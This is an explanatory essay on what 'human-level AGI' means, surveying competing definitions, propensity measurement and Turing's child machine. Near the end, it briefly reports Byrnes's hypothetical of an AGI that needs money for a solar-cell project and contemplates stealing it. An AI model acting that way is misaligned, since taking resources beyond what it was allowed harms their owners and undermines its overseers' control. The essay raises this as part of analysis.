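# Human-Level AI and Human-Like Behaviour: What "Human-Level AGI" Means and Whether Such a System Would Act Like a Person

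## What "human-level" and "human-like" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform, and many set the standard by comparison with people. For example, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) introduces AGI as a system "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". In everyday use, people call this "human-level AI".

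The term "human-level AGI" raises two questions. The first is what a machine must be able to do to count as human-level, and which people it should be compared with. The second is whether such a machine would behave like a person, for example by wanting company, holding grudges or cutting corners.

### As good as people, or like people

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like", terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. It defines human-level intelligence as thinking as well as humans do, and human-like intelligence as thinking the way humans do, by comparable processes. It calls the two "logically independent", meaning that a system can have either one without the other. Many people use "human-like" more broadly, for a system that resembles people in its choices, mistakes or motives as well as in its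 inner workings, and the independence holds for this broader sense too.

Two familiar programs show that human-level ability and human-like behaviour are different things. A chess engine beats every human player by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without feeling nervous or proud. ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, picked keywords out of whatever a user typed and turned them back into a question. It understood nothing and could do almost nothing, yet it passed for a sympathetic listener. Morris and colleagues cite Weizenbaum's work to show how easily people are fooled.

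| | Resembles people | Does not resemble people |
|---|---|---|
| At or above human level on the task | A person; a faithful computer copy of a human brain, if anyone could build one | A chess engine playing chess |
| Below human level on the task | A simple chatbot making conversation | The same chess engine on any task other than chess |

"Human-level" has no meaning until someone names a task, which is why the chess engine appears twice. A reader commenting on the forum post *Taboo “human-level intelligence”* wrote that good chess programs are superhuman in their own narrow domain and "utterly subhuman at everything else". The meaning also depends on which humans are used for comparison. Under the same post, one reader took "human-level" to mean the average person, while another took it to cover anything from the 10th percentile of human ability upwards. According to the post itself, no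 human would be human-level if the term meant being best at everything.

Accurate tests can make the same present-day system look superhuman or incompetent, depending on the tasks chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the capabilities of current AI systems as "jagged". The leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised tests in many professional and scientific subjects but fail at some basic tasks.

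"Human-like" also has several meanings. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of how game-playing programs behave, describes three agents that people see as human-like for different reasons: one moves smoothly, another is careful about risk, and a third follows conversational norms. The agents may have nothing else in common. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) calls "humanlikeness" a suitcase word, meaning a word that people use in several different senses. So a claim that an AI is human-like, just like a claim that it is human-level, should specify in what respect.

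Researchers disagree most about process, meaning how a system arrives at its results. Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by performance alone, so a system could qualify without thinking or understanding as humans do, and without being conscious. They argue on practical grounds that anyone can check a machine's performance, and that performance determines its effects on the world, whereas scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. They allow that measures of process may become usable as research into the inner workings of neural networks advances. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue instead that a definition covering only outward performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build, and that a field that cannot explain how its systems come by their abilities has no principled way to plan its next decade.

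The two views answer different questions. "Level" describes results, so the performance view is better suited to deciding whether a machine is human-level. Process matters more for predicting behaviour. Two systems with equal scores on every test so far may behave differently in the first situation that no test covered, and knowing how each one works would help to predict what it will do.

### Where the term AGI came from

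The earliest reported use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper warning that new manufacturing methods and advanced AI could destabilise relations between armed states. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Morris and colleagues read this as a definition partly about process, because it compares the systems with the brain. But Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain, be conscious, or have any ability beyond those their work requires. His criterion was whether they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

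He also thought real AI systems would probably be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would bypass human equivalence altogether. Even a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would outdo a person, he reasoned, because it would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. The first person known to have used the term therefore distinguished human-level from human-like AI, and expected neither description to fit real systems very well.

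Few AI researchers noticed the paper, and the term was later invented again. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that name in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article a few years after they chose the title. (Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, say the term was popularised in 2001, about a year earlier than Goertzel recalls.) The obvious rival was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it, partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it in a different sense, concerning whether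 a machine really has a mind.

The word "general" was associated with the *g* factor in psychology, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, but it did not at first imply a fixed human standard. The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early essay on how to build AGI, also applies the idea to "lower-level animal-like ability". It places generality on a scale that runs from creatures with hard-wired responses, through animals such as dogs that learn a good deal, to human beings. On that view, it makes sense to speak of an AGI that is only as intelligent as a dog.

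Most people in the field were nonetheless aiming for human-level AI, and the two ideas merged. Goertzel's survey *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) describes the field's aim as general intelligence comparable to that of humans, and perhaps eventually greater. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a roadmap by AGI researchers, gives its subject as "human-level artificial general intelligence (henceforth, AGI)", which makes AGI human-level by definition. More precise, competing definitions have followed. In March 2026, Fortune still called the term "stubbornly amorphous", even though several companies with a combined value of more than a trillion dollars say they are racing to build AGI.

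### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A performance-based definition describes a system's capacity, meaning what it can do when asked. Whether the system would act like a person is a question about its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when the choice is its own. For example, two accountants may have exactly the same skills, including the ability to embezzle, even though only one of them does it.

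AI researchers who study dispositions usually call them "propensities". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one age group or gender when it hands out responsibilities. It finds the best allocation when age and gender are not factors. When they are, its results get worse, even though its ability is unchanged.

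They also give the difference a mathematical form. The standard model in educational testing gives the chance that a test-taker of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* as

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The number *a* fixes how sharply the chance rises. It only ever rises, because more ability never hurts. A disposition is different, since a system can have too much of it or too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore let θ stand for the strength of the disposition and multiply two such curves, one for a lower limit *b*₁ and one for an upper limit *b*₂:

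P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*₁)) · σ(*a*(*b*₂ − θ)).

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, and the factor *A* scales its peak to 1. Success is likely when θ lies between the two limits and less likely on either side. For example, an agent might be offered 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, or a 1% chance of 500 dollars. These are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars on average, so the second offer is best. A reckless agent goes for the 500 and an over-cautious one takes the 10, even if both are good at arithmetic. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and leaves the formula for ability, which is therefore the special case of a trait that nobody can have too much of.

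To test the model, the researchers used prompts to push language models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four dispositions, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks held back for testing, and capacities and dispositions together predicted results better than either did alone. This gain depends on the task. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports a gain for readiness to answer on tests where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied, but notes that a given disposition may be irrelevant in other settings. Because the researchers in the first study induced the dispositions by prompting, it is better evidence that dispositions can be measured than of how any of these models behaves unprompted.

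The follow-up extends the list to 28 dispositions, most of them borrowed from the study of people, such as neuroticism, need for affiliation, need for power and hedonism. Measurement is still rough. A second language model judged which strengths of a disposition would lead to the right answer on each test item. Its range exactly matched the one the item's generator had intended in 30.5% of cases, and came within one step at both ends in 83.2%. A machine can also get a score on a neuroticism scale without having anything a psychologist would recognise as a neurosis. Human psychology separates valuing power as an end from an underlying need for it, and Romero and colleagues say it remains to be shown whether this distinction holds for artificial agents.

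### The making of a language model

Most discussion of AGI now concerns systems built on large language models, whose dispositions come from how they are developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages. In pretraining, developers give a neural network an immense amount of material, much of it text written by people. The network predicts what comes next in the text, and when it predicts badly, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing. Post-training then makes the model useful to people. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, and may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards can be based on human preferences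 or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs or a sum is correct. Finally, developers surround the model with other software. To make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps, they add a harness (the report's word is "scaffolding"), which passes the task to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and repeats the process.

These stages can push a model's behaviour in different directions. Human writing is full of reasoning, excuses and quarrels, so a network that predicts it well must be able to reproduce them. Raters who reward the answers they like will favour some of those habits over others. An automatic check doesn't measure whether an answer is human-like, so code that runs can earn a reward even if no programmer would have written it that way.

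### Why the answer to one question can smuggle in the other

Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that people often define human intelligence by pointing to it, as whatever most humans have. But most humans also have ambition, embarrassment and a fear of death, so this definition picks out those traits along with problem-solving and language. Dietrich and colleagues complain that AI research often conflates human intelligence with the rest of human psychology, and they trace the goal of replicating human intelligence to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Even their own opening sentence refers to "human-level (or human-like)" intelligence without distinguishing the two terms.

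Anyone who pictures human-level AI as an artificial person has therefore already assumed that it would act like one, usually without noticing. Dietrich and colleagues argue that building a machine with a human-like psychology out of curiosity would be wrong, because it would be able to suffer and would probably fear death. Their argument depends on the premise about psychology, since neither the suffering nor the fear follows if the machine only does human work to a human standard. ELIZA is a small counterexample to the opposite and equally easy assumption, that a machine which works differently inside must behave in ways wholly foreign to us.

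Human-level ability and human-like behaviour are logically independent, but they could still occur together nearly every time, much as height and weight are correlated in people. The chess engine has only the first property and the chatbot only the second, but both systems are narrow. A system that could do most of what people do might face pressures that a chess engine does not. For example, it might need motives of some sort to get anything done. Dietrich and colleagues report wide agreement that motivation is an integral part of intelligence, but they say nobody knows what kind of psychology general intelligence needs beyond some general motivational mechanism.

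## Definitions of AGI and what each one demands

The psychology a human-level machine would need depends partly on what it must be able to do, and definitions of AGI differ widely on that. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by two choices. A definition may require that a system can already do certain tasks, or only that it can learn to do them. The required tasks may be all possible ones, all important ones, all those humans can do, or all important ones humans can do. People have used "AGI" for several of the eight resulting combinations.

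### Doing most paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard, the "employment test", in 2005 (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*). It requires programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably.

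Nilsson's test measures the percentage of human jobs that machines can do adequately. OpenAI's definition requires a system to do most work better than people, with little supervision. A system that kept a company's books about as well as the current bookkeeper would count towards Nilsson's percentage but not towards OpenAI's "most".

Morris and colleagues see two advantages in the charter's wording. It makes no assumptions about how the system works inside, and it uses money as a yardstick. One weakness they see is that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, although they may show up indirectly in book sales or chief executives' careers. Another is that if the standard is value actually earned, a system can fail because the law bars it from work it could do well. They therefore want any definition to concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys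 it.

The word "most" also needs a unit, since jobs, hours and wages give different totals, and none of them counts raising one's own children. A good deal of paid work is physical, but Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include physical work. A definition based on paid work also needs a date as well as a list of jobs, because prices change. If machines came to translate documents for almost nothing, translation would make up a much smaller part of economically valuable work, and a system that translates very well could no longer meet the definition, even though it had not become worse at anything.

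### Levels of depth and breadth

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They rate a system on performance (depth), which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth), which is how many tasks it does to that standard. To reach a given level of AGI, a system must meet that level's performance standard on most cognitive tasks.

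| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent English speakers for writing in English. A general system must also manage "metacognitive" tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but it need not do anything physical. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, at Level 1 overall and at Level 2 for a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs.

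The ladder can show when two people who disagree about whether AGI exists just have different levels in mind. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI. Morris and colleagues match that claim to Level 1, many older ideas of AGI to Level 2, and OpenAI's charter to Level 4. On this reading, OpenAI's bar is far above the average worker.

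The ladder doesn't include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues say the tasks should be ones people value in real life, even if they are awkward to measure, and leave the test to future work. Whether a system meets the standard on "most" tasks can depend on whether the testers count mathematics as one task or as forty. The percentiles also rank only the quality of the work, so a system could reach Level 3 while costing a hundred times as much as the people it matched.

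### Learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, taking into account a system's priors (what it has built in before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on). A system gets more credit for handling unfamiliar situations, and less if it had a lot built in or a lot of practice.

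Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after fifty million practice games and the other after ten. They are equal in current performance, but the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A third program whose designers wrote the winning strategy into it would get hardly any credit. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles apply this idea by setting problems that the test-taker should not have seen before.

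The measure needs a range of tasks too, and Chollet uses tasks that fall within human experience. He concedes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". It is also hard to measure a person's head start. A child learns to recognise a dog from very few examples, but with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how many training examples that evolution is worth. Efficiency here means gaining a lot of skill from a little experience, however much computation that takes, so a system that ran a data centre for a month to learn from three examples would still count as learning from three examples.

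### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition that does not mention humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in *E*.

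- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, something that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It might be a maze, a game of chess or a stock market.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
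- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 0.1 for the pair, while an agent with the opposite results scores about 0.0008. Simple environments dominate the score, but there are infinitely many complex ones, and a very intelligent agent earns reward in a great many of them.

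This definition includes every computable task, so it leaves no doubt about which tasks count. It needs no human comparison group, and Legg and Hutter thought human intelligence "far too limited" to serve as the standard. But a thermostat, a dog and a person would each have a score, and the formula sets no threshold for general intelligence. No one can calculate the scores, because no program can find *K*(μ) for every environment. *K* also depends on the programming language, so two people who chose different languages could rank the same agents differently. Finally, the formula does not penalise slow thinking, so an agent that took a million years over each move would lose no points.

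### Working out how to do something new

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks many people picture the wrong kind of machine when they hear "AGI". In *Response to Blake Richards* (Byrnes, 2022), he says they imagine an improved version of today's AI, a program that has learned to do many things. He pictures a system that can work out how to do something it doesn't already know how to do.

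Byrnes's example is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, which the AI program AlphaFold does very well. On the first image, a general AI has protein folding among its many skills. On the second, a general AI may never have folded a protein, but it downloads AlphaFold when someone asks it to fold one. If AlphaFold did not exist, the AI would read the textbooks and invent it. Byrnes uses "general" in its everyday sense, as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", which doesn't imply that the system can do everything.

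His short 2024 FAQ, *Artificial General Intelligence* (also the title of Goertzel's survey), adds another example: an AI that takes seed capital and founds a company as skilfully as the best human chief executive working remotely. Byrnes wrote then that no such AI existed. A reader objected that the two images differ only in degree, because a language model with a longer memory, better reasoning and a robot body would gradually come to look like a new intelligent species. Byrnes replied that this reader already had the right picture, whereas a random ChatGPT user asked to imagine something better would describe a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. He also accepts that no sharp line separates the two kinds of system. So he offers the images mainly to correct people's expectations, not as a test.

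A test would be hard to write in any case. As Byrnes points out elsewhere, no single task shows that a system can figure out something new, because the system may already know how to do it. Unless testers know what the system learned in training, they can only guess what was new to it. The definition also sets no limit on time, help or money, and most people could work out how to build a boat if they had a few years and a library.

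### One imaginary system, six results

Imagine an AI system that does office work better than three-quarters of the professionals in each field and needs little supervision. It can do 40% of all jobs, and because those jobs are well paid, they account for 55% of all wages. It follows manuals it has not seen before and asks for help when instructions are unclear. But it has no body, and it needs thousands of worked examples to learn a kind of problem unlike anything in its training, while a person needs a handful.

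| Definition | Is the office system AGI? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes if "most" work means most wages, no if it means most jobs |
| Nilsson's employment test | 40% of the way there |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, at Level 2, "Competent" |
| Chollet's measure | Low score, because it learns new things so slowly |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | A score that nobody can calculate, and no pass mark |
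| Working out new things (Byrnes) | No |

Everyone who uses this table agrees on what the system can do, and another year of testing would not change the answers.

Reliability would complicate matters further. If the system makes a serious mistake in one task out of 200 and handles 100 tasks a day, it will get through about 61% of days without a serious mistake (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). That would be acceptable at an advertising agency but not at a pharmacy. Of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues review, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's stands out for explicitly requiring a system to be at least as reliable as a human.

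Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly tested the deliberately simplified claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under three other families of definitions, including Chollet's, and could not be settled under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and nobody else has repeated the exercise. Still, the differences in the results depend little on fine judgements in the scoring, because the definitions measure different things.

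### Would people pass?

Critics of AGI definitions often complain that most humans would not meet them, and that no one would meet a definition that required matching the best person at everything. They add that such a standard makes AGI seem further away than it is, because a machine that outperforms most people at most things would still not count.

An ordinary person would not reach even Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, which requires matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. An average accountant meets that standard in accounting but falls far below it in translation, programming and chemistry. Definitions based on learning are easier to meet, because nearly everyone can pick up a new game or find their way around an unfamiliar town. Nearly all of us would fall short of Byrnes's entrepreneur, but that example illustrates a high degree of an ability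 that ordinary people have to a lower degree.

The reply is that a definition most people could meet may no longer mark anything important. New medicines and technologies come from a minority of people, usually working in teams, and much of what people have hoped for or feared from AGI depends on machines doing that sort of work. The complaint shows that "human-level" is a poor name for the demanding threshold, but not that the threshold is useless. The underlying difficulty is that people differ enormously in their abilities, which *Keep the Future Human* lists as the first of two core problems with the idea of human-level AI. One way around this would be to compare the machine with an average person who has had a reasonable amount of training for the job, but that requires deciding how much training is reasonable.

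### Can anything be good at everything?

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher in Montreal, objects to the idea of AGI on mathematical grounds. In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, he appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method beats all others across all possible tasks.

For example, a program has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict the next one. Half of all sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1. If every sequence counts equally, a program that predicts patterns will continue does no better than one that predicts they will break. A method can only do well by making assumptions that suit some tasks and not others.

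Richards concludes that AGI cannot exist if it means being good at every possible task. The theorem covers even bizarre tasks nobody would want done, and he says there is no such proof for the tasks people care about. He accepts that human-level generality is possible, since humans have it, and that a machine might be somewhat more general. But he suspects that designers will always have to decide where a system "places its bets", and that no single system will fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a visit to your grandmother.

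Byrnes answers by asking whether one system could instead *build a system* for each task on that list, including folding proteins, managing traffic and making materials. He suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann, as a young man, could perhaps do this if he had the relevant scientific literature, plenty of computing power and thirty years for each problem. A protein-folding program and a traffic controller have no skills in common, but designing and building them takes many of the same skills. An AI could also copy itself, or train other AIs to do whatever it was bad at.

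Richards had anticipated part of this. He compared such an arrangement to a society in which some people specialise in art and others in science, and wondered whether anyone would call that an AGI. Byrnes says he absolutely would. They disagree mostly about what counts as part of the system. If it is one trained network, Richards is probably right that it will do some things badly. If it includes the tools and assistants the network makes for itself, the theorem gives no reason to expect a gap at any particular task that matters to people. Byrnes's case rests on an admitted guess about what von Neumann could have done ("I dunno! But maybe!"), so it makes the possibility plausible but doesn't prove it.

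Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, use the same theorem more aggressively. They argue that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each, so they call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. That seems too harsh. Legg and Hutter define a score that depends most on simple environments, and they do not require high performance everywhere, whereas the theorem applies when all possibilities count equally. The energy argument also works only if learning one task helps little with the next. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on related tasks can help, but they point out that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other.

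They also deny that people are general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, they write, but he is poor at chess by the standard of an ordinary computer program. People seem general to themselves because they can't see what they are unable to do. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded to this line of argument by saying that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis is describing a brain without those limits.

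### Objections to the concept itself

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything precisely. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them. Even with a representative human to hand, human competence is fitted to a particular way of life. In place of a plain statement that a system *A* is AGI, Majumdar proposes one with four blanks to fill in:

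AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*).

*T* is the set of tasks. The letter μ, which Legg and Hutter used for an environment, here stands for how often each task comes up. Π is how performance is scored, and *B* is the budget of computation, memory, practice, time and outside tools. Majumdar's basic measure of generality is the average score across tasks, weighted by μ.

The task frequencies can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on desk tasks and 0.2 on physical ones, and the pass mark is 0.7. It passes with an average of 0.83 if nine tasks in ten are desk tasks, but fails with 0.55 if only half are. Majumdar also offers a stricter measure, the score that a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is 5%, the same system scores only 0.2 even when nine tasks in ten are desk tasks, because physical tasks make up the other 10% and the measure excludes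 only half of them.

Majumdar also argues, drawing on classic results about what computers cannot decide, that no program can correctly determine whether every system is AGI. Those results apply to most interesting questions about what programs do, yet software companies still test their products and accept some risk of error. Testers of AGI could do the same. The four blanks are more useful, because they require people to specify which humans, tasks, costs and tools they have in mind. Once filled in, they can produce a good standard, such as "at the level of the median licensed accountant, on these 500 tasks, in eight hours, with a spreadsheet".

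Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask who gets to define AGI. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health or well-being, because the word both describes something and expresses approval of it. Anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having, and that is partly an ethical and political decision. They find such decisions throughout the literature. OpenAI's charter favours paid work over unpaid work. Most definitions compare the machine with a single person, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom has also compared it with all of humanity combined. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that language models had achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, which implies that the things those models did badly, such as arithmetic and sticking to facts, are less important.

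They are especially critical of Morris and colleagues, who set out to provide a neutral common language but leave out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call that choice unexplained. This is a little unfair, since Morris and colleagues do say that robotics lags behind other areas of AI and that a body may be one of several routes to general intelligence. But the slow progress of robotics is a reason to expect machines to fail physical tasks, not to leave those tasks out of a test of generality. Somebody who thinks that nursing or cooking takes intelligence could reasonably object to the omission.

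Values affect what a definition of AGI measures, but the results can still be matters of fact. Doctors make a value judgement when they decide which blood pressure counts as unhealthy, but a patient's reading doesn't depend on that judgement. Similarly, people can disagree about whether a definition of AGI should include cooking and still agree on whether a robot has cooked dinner.

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), meaning AI that can learn to surpass humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They want researchers to build specialised systems instead of one that does everything, so the AI that predicts how proteins fold would not also do the laundry.

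SAI avoids the assumption that human abilities are the natural limit of what matters, but it otherwise brings back the problems it was supposed to solve. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful. They suggest economic value or social agreement as possible standards, which reopens the arguments about OpenAI's charter. Measured learning speed, like an average score, depends on which skills the testers choose. And a system that could learn to beat humans at any human task would be general by most people's standards. Byrnes would call it AGI, and would expect it to build separate machines for folding proteins and folding laundry if it needed to do both.

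### How much a better definition would settle

Analysing definitions this way can rule some out. Majumdar points out that no machine could solve every problem, because mathematicians have proved that no program can predict in every case whether another program will ever stop. The analysis can also show that two people are using different definitions rather than disagreeing, as when one says AGI has arrived, meaning Level 1, and the other says it hasn't, meaning Level 4. This doesn't require exact boundaries. An article quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* observes that people recognise clear cases without them: humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, even though it is good at arithmetic.

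More powerful systems will not necessarily settle the argument over which of the remaining definitions to use. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts", words that both describe and praise, so that competent speakers keep arguing about them however much evidence they have. It also matters who chooses the definition, because a company may profit from a particular answer, and OpenAI and Microsoft once made the terms of a contract depend on it. A regulator worried about job losses has good reason to use an economic definition, and a scientist studying learning has good reason to use Chollet's.

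Definitions also leave open what a system would be like to deal with. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the reward and the agent pursues it, whatever it is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that this treats intelligence purely as skill at reaching goals, and they suggest that judging which goals are worth having could be part of intelligence too. Byrnes describes AGI more as a character. He imagines a system that is working on a better solar cell, realises that it needs more computing power and therefore money, and wonders about stealing some. He counts working out that it needs money as part of what makes the system general, but a system could do that without ever thinking of theft.

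Definitions alone also can't show which abilities occur together in practice. They allow for the imaginary office system, which did 40% of all jobs but learned unfamiliar things very slowly. Whether anyone could build it is an empirical question. Many jobs change from year to year, and a system that needed retraining after each change might not keep doing them for long.

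## Human-level as a learner, or as a trained system

The imaginary office system works as well as an experienced professional, but a schoolchild would be better at learning to solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. Whether the system is human-level depends on which ability counts. A newborn and a surgeon are both human, but only the surgeon can operate. A machine might match the newborn, meaning it would reach adult competence if given a childhood's worth of experience, or it might match the surgeon, meaning it has that competence now, regardless of how it acquired it.

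A system can be judged as a learner, by how well it acquires skills from experience, or as a trained system, by the knowledge and skills it has after training. Chollet's definition of intelligence is about learners, and OpenAI's charter is about trained systems. In people the two kinds of ability go together, because nobody becomes a surgeon without being good at learning. A machine can learn slowly and still become skilled, because its developer can give it more practice than any person could fit into a lifetime.

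### Turing's child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the imitation game, ended with the question of how to build a machine that could play it. Turing thought a good player would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty programmers working at his pace would need fifty years to write that much, provided they never threw anything away.

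Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that the machine would need about as much teaching as a human child. The first design would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it.

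Turing didn't think a teacher could teach a machine much with rewards and punishments alone, because they carry no more information than the number of times the teacher applies them. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". He therefore thought the machine would also need to take instructions in some language.

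According to *Child machines*, Diane Proudfoot's history of the idea, Turing's own attempts went badly. In the 1940s he had no suitable computer, so he relied on people carrying out rules with pencil and paper. One of his designs started with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled its provisional instructions, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. It learned so slowly that Turing found the results disappointing, and he admitted that his method was not much like teaching a child.

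Donald Michie, who had discussed the child machine with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, later argued that researchers should aim for a "human-type" machine as well as a human-level one. By his standards HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was human-level but not human-type. Michie thought that a teacher and a machine needed some rapport, and that without it the machine's education would probably fail. If he was right, a machine would have to be somewhat human-like before it could reach human level through teaching. Language models have since acquired a great deal of adult knowledge without such a teacher, so rapport is not necessary for competence in general. It might still matter for a machine that has to learn a job from the people around it.

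### A gifted teenager with no training

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025) that the term "AGI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", meaning programs that could play chess and do nothing else. Pretraining, he said, then made the idea of a finished, all-purpose mind seem natural, because more pretraining improved a model at almost everything. But by that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning, meaning they keep learning throughout life.

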